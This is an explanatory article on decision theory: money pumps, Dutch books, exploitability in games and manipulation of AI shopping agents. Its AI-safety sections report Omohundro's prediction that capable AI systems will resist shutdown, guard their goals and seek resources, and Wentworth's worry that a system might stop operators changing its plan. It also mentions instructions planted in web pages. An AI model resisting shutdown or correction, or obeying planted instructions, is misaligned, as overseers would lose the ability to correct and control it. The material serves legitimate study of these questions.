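# Three ways an AI agent loses value: strategic exploitation, money pumps and manipulation

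## What does it mean for an agent to lose value to someone else?

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is any system that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm, a trading program, or an AI model with a web browser and a payment card. An agent loses value to someone else when another party's conduct leaves it, or the people it acts for, worse off than they could have been. Philosophers and economists have studied such losses for about a century, mostly to work out what rational choice requires. AI researchers took up the subject because of an argument that capable AI systems will come to choose in a particular, mathematically consistent way to avoid losing value.

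Suppose a small architecture office asks an AI shopping agent to buy a monitor. The office is the principal, the party the agent acts for. The agent could waste $9 of the office's money in at least three ways.

An agent may lose value because its preferences run in a circle. For example, an agent has monitor A on order, but it ranks B above A for the larger screen, C above B for the sharper picture, and A above C for the extra ports. A dealer offers to replace A with B for $3, then B with C for $3, then C with A for $3. The agent accepts each offer because it thinks the better monitor is worth the $3. It ends up with A again and $9 less. A money pump is a series of trades like this, in which the agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up with less than it could have kept by not trading.

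Now suppose the agent has a consistent ranking and a budget of $209. It always rejects a seller's first two prices and accepts the third if it is within budget. The seller would accept $200 for the monitor, but has dealt with this software before and knows both its bargaining rule and its budget. So the seller names two unreasonable prices and then asks for $209. The agent still prefers this purchase to going without a monitor, and has lost $9 only in comparison with what a less predictable buyer would have paid. This is strategic exploitation, in which an opponent predicts an agent's strategy and plays the best response, which is the strategy that does best against it.

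An agent that ranks its options and bargains well can still lose value if someone lies to it. Suppose two models would serve the office equally well, one at $191 and one at $200, and the seller falsely says that the cheaper one is discontinued. The agent buys the $200 one, which would be the sensible choice if the claim were true. Manipulation means causing a loss through what the agent reads or hears, whether by deception, selective evidence, persuasion or instructions planted in a web page.

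A consistent ranking of the three monitors would have stopped the swaps, but it would not have protected the agent from the seller who waits for the third offer or from the lie.

### Preference, utility and coherence

Decision theorists have a precise account of what is wrong with the circular ranking, based on the idea of preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B. If it also ranks B at least as high as A, it is indifferent between them; if not, it strictly prefers A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, while a view popular among economists equates preference with choice itself. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales defines an AI system's preferences behaviourally, as dispositions to pick one option over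 another. We can use this definition to predict what a system will do without deciding whether it has a mind.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. For putting options in order, any numbers in the right order will do. Risk demands more, because the agent then has to weigh how much better one outcome is than another against how likely each is. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure these distances with gambles. Set the utility of having no monitor at 0 and the utility of a new monitor at 1. Then look for the gamble between those two outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good as a refurbished monitor. If it turns out to be a three-in-four chance of the new monitor and otherwise nothing, the refurbished one has a utility of 0.75:

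0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

The left-hand side is the gamble's expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The agent can use it to decide new cases. If a dealer delivers a new monitor four times out of five, and otherwise delivers nothing and charges nothing, the expected utility of ordering from that dealer is 0.8. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore choose this dealer over the refurbished monitor.

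The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, the refurbished monitor would score 4, the dealer's offer would score 4.2, and the agent would make the same choices. So without further assumptions, we cannot compare the agent's utilities with the seller's, or say that one lost more than the other gained.

An agent is coherent when its preferences and beliefs fit a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on the online reference work Arbital, gives an example of incoherent beliefs, in which someone puts the chance of a coin landing heads at 60% and the chance of tails at 70%. By those probabilities, an offer of 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so the person will give up a whole apple for a guaranteed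 0.8. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose whatever happens.

### The four axioms and what they deliver

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can capture. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning outcomes with known probabilities attached, and laid down four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any A and B, the agent weakly prefers A to B, or B to A, or both.
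- **Transitivity:** if it weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if it weakly prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some other outcome C is mixed into both.

Their representation theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all the lotteries that can be built from a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The agent that swaps monitors has no such function because it violates transitivity. The function would have to assign B a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C.

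The theorem concerns only how an observer can describe the agent. A system that satisfies the axioms need not store a utility function or calculate with one. It chooses as if it did, and Bales notes that the difference is unimportant for prediction. The theorem also involves no traders or losses, so showing that an agent that violates an axiom can lose money takes a separate argument, with a specific sequence of offers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, which suits roulette better than shopping, where the odds are usually unknown. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar result, with a different set of axioms, for agents that have to rely on their own estimates. In his theorem, the agent's preferences determine its probabilities as well as its utilities.

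People disagree about how reasonable the axioms are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a rational agent must, as completeness requires, be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would never risk death for $10, although they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

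Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In the version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that $1 million has more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies that it has less. No utility function allows both preferences, though many thoughtful people are drawn to both.

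### Worse off by whose measure?

Whether an agent has lost value depends on the standard used, and three are common: the agent's own preferences, the principal's interests, and the money left at the end.

Theorists usually judge loss by the agent's own preferences. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the future behaviour of AI systems, describes exploitation as a loss of resources that brings the system nothing it values in return. This standard is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of what is worth having. But it is awkward to apply to circular preferences. The shopping agent welcomed every swap, and a circular ranking gives no fixed basis for calling the agent's last position worse than its first.

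Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* deals with this by assuming that the agent also has a coherent preference for money, or for something money can buy. Its example is a traveller who always prefers the next city to the present one, and so pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to San Jose and another $50 back to Berkeley. Under that assumption, the round trip counts as a loss because the traveller ends up in the same place with $150 less. The monitor swaps need the same assumption to count as a loss.

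Even so, an observer who infers the agent's values from its behaviour alone can never establish that it lost value. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the researcher Rohin Shah with the point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. The shopping agent, for example, might value swapping monitors. To count the $9 as a loss by the agent's own values, the observer needs evidence from outside the episode, such as a record of the agent refusing to pay when it would get nothing in return.

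An agent's values can also change. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The agent does well by its new goal but terribly by its original one. Anyone who measures loss by the agent's preferences therefore has to say when the agent held them.

For a deployed agent, the principal's interests usually matter more than the agent's own preferences. Arbital notes that programmers may object to circular taxi rides from their own perspective, whatever the AI prefers. The two measures can easily differ. Suppose training has left the shopping agent with a strong preference for fast delivery, and it pays $9 to have the monitor arrive on Saturday at an office that is closed until Monday. The office has lost $9, even though the agent has lost nothing by its own preferences.

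Money is the easiest of the three to observe, and unlike utility it can be compared between the parties, since $9 is the same amount to the dealer as to the office. But it is a crude measure of value. If the agent pays an extra $9 for a warranty that the office wants, the office's balance falls although nobody has lost anything. Suppose instead that a seller wants to clear a surplus of a worse monitor that sells for $9 less, and falsely tells the agent that the better one is discontinued. If the agent buys the worse monitor, the office has $9 more than it would have had, but it gets a screen it would not have chosen.

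### From avoiding losses to maximizing utility

The subject matters in AI safety because of an argument that sufficiently capable AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximizers. It holds that a trader can lead any agent that violates the axioms into a sure loss, and that sufficiently capable systems will not be open to such losses. They will therefore satisfy the axioms and, by the representation theorem, maximize expected utility. Bales traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, but rejects it in this simple form. Both Bales and Omohundro call an agent "exploited" when it falls into such a sure loss. Game theorists, however, use "exploitability" to mean how far a strategy's payoff falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays the best response to it.

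Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected pressure toward coherence to come from several sources. Omohundro argued that rivals in a market have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take money from it, and that natural selection works on animals in a similar way. Both forces act only on weaknesses that some competitor is already using, but an AI system able to redesign itself would have reason to look for every possible weakness and remove those that can be fixed with little enough effort. According to Arbital, the system does not need a concept of irrationality, because any training process or designer that penalizes obvious waste will tend to remove the behaviour that produces it.

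If the conclusion holds, it can be used to predict the behavior of systems that nobody has built yet. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification, try to prevent harm to themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took explicit steps against it. The lecture's example was a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off because it can't win games while it is off.

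## How do cyclic or incomplete preferences lead to a sure loss?

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of a money pump in 1955, and credited it to Norman Dalkey. A candidate for a university job has three possible contracts in view: a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs only $500 each time, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a dean who takes $20 for each change of contract. With a fee of $1, and a candidate who starts with A, the exchanges run as follows:

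| Offer | Candidate gives up | Candidate receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

The candidate holds A again and is $3 poorer, and would accept a fourth exchange for the same reason as the first.

Charging $1 per trade works only if the candidate values each preferred option at least $1 more than the alternative. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, however small, so the dean can charge a cent if a dollar is too much. Without this assumption, an agent could have cyclic preferences and avoid a sure loss by never paying for anything.

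Sensible people can have cyclic preferences. Suppose you can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in your coffee and two, or between two and three, so in those cases you choose less sugar for your health. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you like three better. You then prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Majority voting can also produce a cycle. If three partners in a firm rank the contracts A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An agent that follows the majority on each pair has cyclic preferences, even though each partner's ranking is consistent.

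### When the agent cannot compare two options

Incomplete preferences lead to a loss in a different way. Suppose the architecture office's shopping agent has ordered a monitor that comes with $10 of store credit (A). The agent ranks the same monitor without the credit (A-minus) below A. The seller also stocks an office chair (B). Nobody has told the agent how to weigh monitors against chairs, so it has no preference between the chair and the monitor, with or without the credit.

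This distinguishes a gap in an agent's preferences from indifference. An agent indifferent between the monitor and the chair would take whichever came with $10 of credit.

The seller first offers to swap A for B. The agent does not prefer A to B, so it may accept. The seller then offers to swap B for A-minus. The agent does not prefer B to A-minus either, so it may accept again. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with the monitor it started with and $10 less credit.

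The agent could also have refused either swap without violating any preference, whereas the job candidate had a reason to accept every exchange. Gustafsson calls a pump "non-forcing" when the agent may decline at some step, and doubts that such pumps are good schemes for an exploiter. If the agent stops after the first swap, the seller has only exchanged a chair for a monitor.

### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

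A Dutch book does to inconsistent beliefs what a money pump does to cyclic preferences. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s exactly which beliefs are open to one. Suppose an agent states a price for each of a finite list of events. At that price it will buy or sell any number of tickets that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Write pᵢ for the price of event i, and sᵢ for the number of tickets the agent buys, with a negative number for tickets it sells. The agent's net gain is then

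Σ sᵢ(eᵢ − pᵢ)

where eᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. According to de Finetti's theorem, a bettor can choose the numbers sᵢ so that this sum is negative however events turn out if and only if no probability distribution gives the events those prices.

For example, suppose an agent charges 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it does not. A bettor who buys both pays 90 cents and collects $1 whatever the weather, so the agent loses 10 cents. By the other half of the theorem, an agent whose prices match a probability distribution cannot be forced into a sure loss. Every combination of tickets then has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, and a quantity that averages zero cannot be negative in every case.

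The theorem applies only to beliefs, so the job candidate could have perfect probabilities and still lose $3 to the dean. The theorem also requires the agent to buy and sell at the same price. A cautious agent might buy rain tickets only below 30 cents and sell them only above 60, and no bettor can make a sure profit from that range alone.

Caution about unknown odds can cost an agent money in another way. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider an agent that can rank every bet but favours bets with known odds. Given a fair coin and an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls, the agent prefers a $100 ticket on heads to one on red, and a $100 ticket on tails to one on black.

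Suppose an announcer will soon reveal whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning that the coin is heads and the ball is red, or the coin is tails and the ball is black. If they match, the heads ticket and the red ticket pay in the same cases, so the agent will be indifferent between them. Suppose also that if the agent hears they don't match, it will like the red ticket at least as much as the heads ticket. Then whatever the agent hears, it will like the red ticket at least as much as the heads ticket, even though it now prefers the heads ticket.

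A dealer can exploit this reversal. The agent holds a heads ticket with a $1 charge attached, and after the announcement the dealer will offer to swap it for a red ticket with no charge. The agent foresees that it would accept. But it now prefers a heads ticket with $2 in charges to a red ticket with none, so it pays another dollar to skip the announcement and the swap. It could have kept the heads ticket for the original $1 by listening to the announcement and declining the swap. If the agent would instead prefer heads to red on hearing of a mismatch, the same argument works with tickets on tails and black.

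Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that a money pump counts against a set of preferences only if some other preferences are safe from pumps. De Finetti's theorem shows that some beliefs are safe from a sure loss, but it is less settled whether any preferences are. In one proposed counterexample, a trader offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades. The agent may leave with its winnings at any stage, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay a fee. Each offer looks good to anyone who prefers more money to less. Gustafsson replies that an agent that looks ahead is never rationally required to accept them all.

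### Looking ahead

A money pump shows that something is wrong with an agent's preferences only if the agent knows beforehand what the trader will offer. Otherwise the loss may come from ignorance, since anyone can lose to a better-informed trader. But an agent that knows the offers in advance can plan for them.

The job candidate can avoid the pump, despite having cyclic preferences, by working backwards from the dean's last offer. A candidate holding B would pay $1 for A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A and $3 poorer, which is worse than stopping at C. The candidate will therefore refuse the second offer, and so can treat the first as a plain chance to get C for $1. The candidate accepts it and stops there, with a contract they prefer to the original even after paying $1.

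*Money-Pump Arguments* describes another pump, which works on candidates who look ahead. The dean again makes up to three offers to a candidate who holds A, but now the conversation ends as soon as the candidate accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. Exchange A for C, free of charge.

A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps A and pays nothing. But at the third offer, the candidate would take C, which ranks above A. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C, so the candidate would take B, which ranks above C. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. The candidate prefers A to B by more than a dollar, and so pays the dean $1 for A, the contract the candidate already holds. The pump works because the candidate foresees these later choices and pays to avoid them. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson raises the loss above $1 million.

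Critics had a good objection to earlier pumps of this type. To work backwards through every offer, the agent has to assume that it would choose rationally even at points it could reach only by a mistake, but an agent that has just made a mistake may have no reason to trust its next choice. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this problem because in its pump the recommended choice always ends the trading. The dean's three offers have the same feature. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then still trust itself at the second offer. If it would rationally accept B there, it should have paid the dollar. If it would rationally refuse B, it would still trust itself at the third offer, where it would take C, so it should have accepted B. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so refusing the first offer was not rational.

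### Sticking to a plan

The candidate could also resolve at the start to refuse everything, and then stick to that plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen is its best-known defender. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

In the simplest version, the candidate keeps to the plan at the third offer despite preferring C to A. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the candidate's preferences should already reflect everything they care about, including any value they place on keeping resolutions. In another version, the candidate adopts the plan by coming to prefer A to C, which avoids the loss only by removing the cycle. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." He takes the same view of an experimental finding that people don't let others pump them indefinitely,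 since those who change their preferences to stop the losses have learned the argument's lesson.

The candidate might instead make it impossible to accept the later offers, but the dean's set-up doesn't include that option, and if it did, the dean could charge for it. Or the candidate might hate being pumped and count that as part of the outcome. Gustafsson replies that the chance to have something free is a sunk cost once it has gone, and that caring about it for its own sake is irrational. He treats a second-order preference for keeping one's plans in much the same way, since any such preference already belongs among the candidate's ordinary preferences.

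These are objections to calling the resolute candidate rational. They don't show that the candidate loses money, and the prediction about AI depends on losses. An engineer could build a system that carries out its original plan even if its preferences change along the way, and the dean would get no money from it. AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of this idea under the name "updatelessness". Such a system also raises the question of what counts as a preference. If an AI system's preferences are its dispositions to choose, as Bales proposes, then a system that reliably keeps A at the third offer does not prefer C to A in that situation, whatever it would choose in others.

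### A rule for agents with gaps

Sticking to a plan is much easier for an agent with incomplete preferences, because it need never choose something it likes less.

Consider the shopping agent again, with its monitor and no view about the chair. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would refuse the seller's first swap as a precaution. Swapping might lead to the monitor without the credit, which is worse than what the agent has, and it cannot lead to anything the agent prefers. So the simple pump fails. But Gustafsson then builds another pump that exploits the precaution itself. The seller makes the following offers, and acceptance again ends the trading:

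1. Pay $1 and keep the monitor.
2. Pay $2 and keep the monitor.
3. Swap the monitor for the chair, free of charge.
4. Either keep the monitor free of charge, or take the chair and pay $1.

At the last step the agent has no preference between the options, so it might choose either. If it refuses the free chair at the third step, it risks paying $1 for the same chair and can't get anything it prefers to a free one, so as a precaution it would accept. The second step is therefore a choice between the monitor at a cost of $2 and the free chair. The agent has no preference there either, so it might pay the $2. Because refusing the first offer carries that risk, a cautious agent pays $1 at once for a monitor it could have kept for nothing.

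One reply is that the agent controls its later choices and can avoid the bad ones. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule for doing this, which is that the agent never chooses anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. If the agent refuses to pay $1 at the first step, the rule forbids it to pay $2 at the second. If it refuses the free chair at the third step, it may not pay $1 for the chair at the fourth. It ends up with a free monitor or a free chair and has lost nothing.

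The rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what is coming and it looks ahead. Such an agent proceeds only if some later option is no worse than anything it is turning down, so the rule always leaves it something to choose. The agent also never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one. A forbidden option is worse than something the agent has already turned down. If a permitted option were worse than the forbidden one, then by transitivity it would also be worse than the option turned down, and the rule would have forbidden it too.

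Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires a similar policy, that of following a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. At the fourth step, the free chair is no longer available. In his view, an agent that has no preference between a free monitor and a chair for $1 has no reason to avoid the chair merely because it once refused a better deal. He relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options the agent can still reach.

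Even if Gustafsson is right, Thornley's rule is enough to block this pump. A designer could stop the losses by adding the rule, without making the preferences complete. This matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, full independence and continuity all assume completeness. Without it, he can still argue against strict cycles and for a weaker form of independence. He also has another argument for completeness, based on behaviour, which Elga and Gustafsson list as forthcoming.

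### Do such rules complete the preferences after all?

Thornley's rule needs extending when chance is involved. Suppose the seller tosses a coin. On heads, the agent chooses between a free monitor and a chair for $1. On tails, it chooses between a free chair and a monitor for $1. An agent with a gap between the two might pay for the chair on heads and the monitor on tails. This follows the rule, because the agent never takes anything worse than an option it turned down. But it pays $1 for an even chance of a monitor or a chair, when taking the free item each time would have given it the same chance at no cost.

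Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, handles such cases with a rule for choosing whole plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable and follows any of them that was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule will neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain. The agent's preferences may have gaps, but they must not contain a cycle in which any step is a strict preference.

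The result covers agents that reconsider their plans at every step and agents that reason backwards from the end. When chance is involved, the result for agents that reconsider also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Agents that reason backwards don't need that condition, but they do need the new rule. Petersen shows that if they use an earlier rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley instead, they can still end up worse off than they need be.

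Petersen is interested in gaps because of Thornley's proposal for AI systems that people can shut down. Thornley proposes giving a system no preference between futures in which it shuts down at different times, so that it has no reason to spend resources on getting the shutdown button pressed or on preventing it. The proposal would be of little use if the rule that protects the system from losses also removed the gap.

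John Wentworth, who had argued earlier that incomplete preferences lead agents to choose dominated strategies, thinks this is roughly what happens. In a reply to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth says the agent chooses one of its acceptable plans at the outset and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For shutdown, Wentworth cares about what the system does, and it might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, then stop its operators from changing that.

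Petersen answers that choosing an option is different from preferring it. An agent that takes B from a menu of A, B and a slightly better version of A may take the better A the next time it sees the same menu, which it could not do if it had come to prefer B. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone toward the water. Petersen also points out that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements meant to stop the system from interfering with the button.

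The coin-toss case gives some support to both of them. Apart from the wasteful plan, the agent has three plans to choose from: always take the monitor, always take the chair, or take whichever is free. An agent with complete preferences could choose the first if it valued the monitor over a dollar more than the chair, the second if it valued the chair over a dollar more than the monitor, and the third if it valued them about equally. So Wentworth is right that somebody who watches a single run will see no sign that the agent's preferences are incomplete. But the agent could have chosen any of the three plans before it started, and could do so again if the whole episode were rerun. An observer could detect the incompleteness by repeating the episode, or by adding a dollar to one of the options and finding that it made no difference.

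The harder case is an agent that meets choices it hadn't foreseen. Petersen proves that if the new choices involve no new outcomes, the agent loses no freedom to choose arbitrarily. New outcomes can reduce that freedom, but only up to a limit. If all outcomes are sorted into groups so that the agent can compare any two within a group but none across groups, at least as many outcomes stay open to arbitrary choice as there are groups. For example, if monitors form one group and chairs another, the agent can always choose freely between the best monitor and the best chair. The proofs don't cover cases that combine chance events with unforeseen choices, which an agent in the real world would surely face.

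### Safe without being coherent

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and proved that behaviour can meet this definition without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions.

An agent that refuses every trade will never lose money to a trader, whatever its preferences, but it will also miss every good offer. Cubitt and Sugden tested whether also requiring an agent to take up gains, which they call maximal opportunism, would ensure consistency. They found that behaviour can both avoid sure losses and meet this requirement while still violating all the standard assumptions.

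Restoring consistency required two more conditions. Together with maximal opportunism, these imply that the agent chooses according to a ranking of its options and obeys the sure-thing principle. Under that principle, which is related to the independence axiom, a choice between two acts should not depend on cases in which both have the same result. So anyone who argues that an agent is coherent because it can't be money-pumped needs to defend additional assumptions.

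### Why continuity has no true money pump

Even with that help, money-pump arguments still cannot establish the continuity axiom, which says that if B is ranked between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would rather have one bar for certain than accept any risk of death, however small, for the second.

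An exploiter can make some money from such a person. Suppose the person is going to receive two candy bars, along with a tiny chance of death. The exploiter offers to remove the risk for a fixed fee, say $1. The person will pay whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, because no chance is small enough to ignore. The exploiter can therefore collect $1 for a service that is arbitrarily close to worthless.

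But the dollar always buys some reduction in the risk of death, however small, so it is not a sure loss, and Gustafsson calls the argument "almost" a money-pump argument. His conclusion therefore also requires the principle that a rational agent would not pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small improvement. He grants that this is less secure than the principle that a rational agent would not pay for something it could get for free. It is particularly doubtful for an agent that regards death as infinitely worse than going without a candy bar.

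No pump can force a sure loss on every agent that violates continuity. Gustafsson describes a rule that compares gambles by their chances of the worst possible outcome, and looks at the next worst only if those chances are equal. If the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes, the rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. It violates continuity, yet no pump can lead an agent that follows it into a sure loss. Since the representation theorem also requires continuity, such an agent is not an expected-utility maximizer in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. An AI system that always chose the option with the lowest risk of one kind of catastrophe, and considered everything else only to break ties, would be safe from pumps for the same reason.

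### States or whole histories?

All the money pumps for preferences assume that the agent cares only about what it ends up with, not how it got there. The dean's candidate, for example, ranks only the three contracts. Some decision theorists think that, strictly speaking, preferences should rank whole histories of the world. On that view, a candidate who goes from A to C to B and back to A may like changing contracts, and may consider $3 a fair price for the changes.

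Paying repeatedly to swap goods is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an office prefers a monitor on weekdays, for drawing, and a projector at weekends, for public talks. It pays a neighbour $1 to swap the monitor for the projector every Friday evening, and another $1 to swap back every Monday. The office keeps paying, but it gets what it wants each time. Its preferences aren't cyclic, because it treats a monitor on Tuesday and a monitor on Saturday as different options.

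A proper money pump needs offers that all concern the same moment. Suppose an office choosing equipment for next Monday prefers a monitor to a projector, a projector to a printer, and a printer to a monitor. A neighbour can swap vouchers for these items with the office, charging a small fee each time, until the office holds its first voucher again and has less money. This works even if the office's preferences are over whole histories, as long as it cares only about what it has on Monday and how much it has paid. It fails if the office also cares about which vouchers it traded along the way.

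Those who prefer to start from states object that nobody faces a choice between complete histories of the world, and that a theory of such choices would have almost no content. The second objection is close to Rohin Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function. Defenders of histories reply that an agent will be indifferent to most details of the past, so in practice it can group histories and treat each group as a single outcome.

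*Money-Pump Arguments* proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson then argues that a rational agent left with A minus a dollar must be indifferent to whether it could have kept A for free. If so, the candidate cannot escape the dean's money pump by counting "being pumped" as an extra loss. But Gustafsson accepts that this requirement goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, because it restricts what an agent may rationally care about.

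Training an AI system involves no such restriction. A system could come to care about how it reached an outcome, and refuse to pay for anything it could earlier have kept for free. The dean's three offers would then fail, and the system might still maximize the expected value of some utility function over histories. But to predict its next choice, we would need to know which features of its past that function depends on.

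## How can an opponent beat an agent whose preferences are consistent?

An agent with complete, transitive preferences and coherent probabilities can still lose to an opponent who knows its next move. Game theorists can measure this weakness exactly in two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins whatever the other loses.

A strategy in such a game may be mixed, meaning that the player picks among its moves at random with fixed probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a value, v. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that holds the first player to v. The exploitability of a strategy σ is the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff:

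exploitability(σ) = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

Here u(σ, τ) is the first player's average payoff when the first player plays σ and the opponent plays τ. In a zero-sum game, the opponent does best by minimizing this payoff, so the first player's worst case is the payoff against a best response.

In rock-paper-scissors at stakes of 1, a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing. The value is 0, since the rules treat both players alike. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, is open to an opponent who always plays paper. Paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, so the player's average payoff is

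0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rock, quarter paper, quarter scissors | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

A related measure, NashConv, adds up the most that each player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv equals the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities, so it is 0.25 when the half-rock player faces a uniform one.

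Researchers scale this sum differently, so published figures may not be directly comparable. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, call the sum "exploitability" and divide it by twice the range of payoffs, which would turn 0.25 into 0.0625. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average gain per player, which would be 0.125. It also gives a reason to measure against a best response. A program that does well against a fixed set of opponents may have learned only their particular flaws, and a new opponent may find flaws in the program.

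### Always rock, and perfectly coherent

Suppose an agent believes that its opponent will play scissors with probability 0.8, and rock and paper with probability 0.1 each. Given those beliefs, rock has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, scissors 0 and paper −0.7, so the agent maximizes expected utility by playing rock. Its probabilities add up to one and it prefers more money to less, so no one can money-pump it or make a Dutch book against it. But if the opponent plays paper, the agent loses 1 every round.

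An opponent can beat a consistent agent by predicting its moves, even if the agent learns from past play. Suppose the agent starts with an open mind, assumes that the opponent draws every move from the same unknown mixture, and updates its estimate of that mixture by Bayes' rule. Its forecast will follow the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, and it will play the best reply to that forecast. The agent is coherent in every round, but an opponent who knows this rule and how the agent breaks ties can work out the forecast from the record of play and beat the agent's next move each time. The agent's only mistake is to assume that the opponent ignores what it does.

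Coherence alone gives this agent no reason to randomize. The expected utility of a mixed strategy is an average over its moves, so it can't be higher than that of the best move. An agent that expects uniform play values all three moves at 0, and may as well always play rock. Randomizing is strictly better only if the agent thinks the opponent can predict its strategy and respond to it. The agent then compares a sure loss of 1 from any fixed move with an average of 0 from the uniform mix. So the agent is protected by an accurate belief about the opponent, which the axioms don't guarantee. Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle's theorem applies the Dutch book test to all the players of a game together, which is more demanding than the test this agent passes by itself.

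### What safety costs

A minimax strategy is one that guarantees the value of the game, and its exploitability is zero. Finding one usually means choosing probabilities that leave the opponent nothing to aim at. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested language models on a lopsided game of matching pennies. The player wins $1.50 by matching the opponent on heads and $1.00 by matching on tails, but loses $1.50 when it picks heads and the opponent picks tails, and $1.00 the other way round. If the player picks heads with probability p, it earns on average

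- 1.5p − (1 − p) = 2.5p − 1 against heads
- −1.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2.5p against tails

Unless p is 0.4, one of these is negative. At 0.4 both are zero, which is the value of the game.

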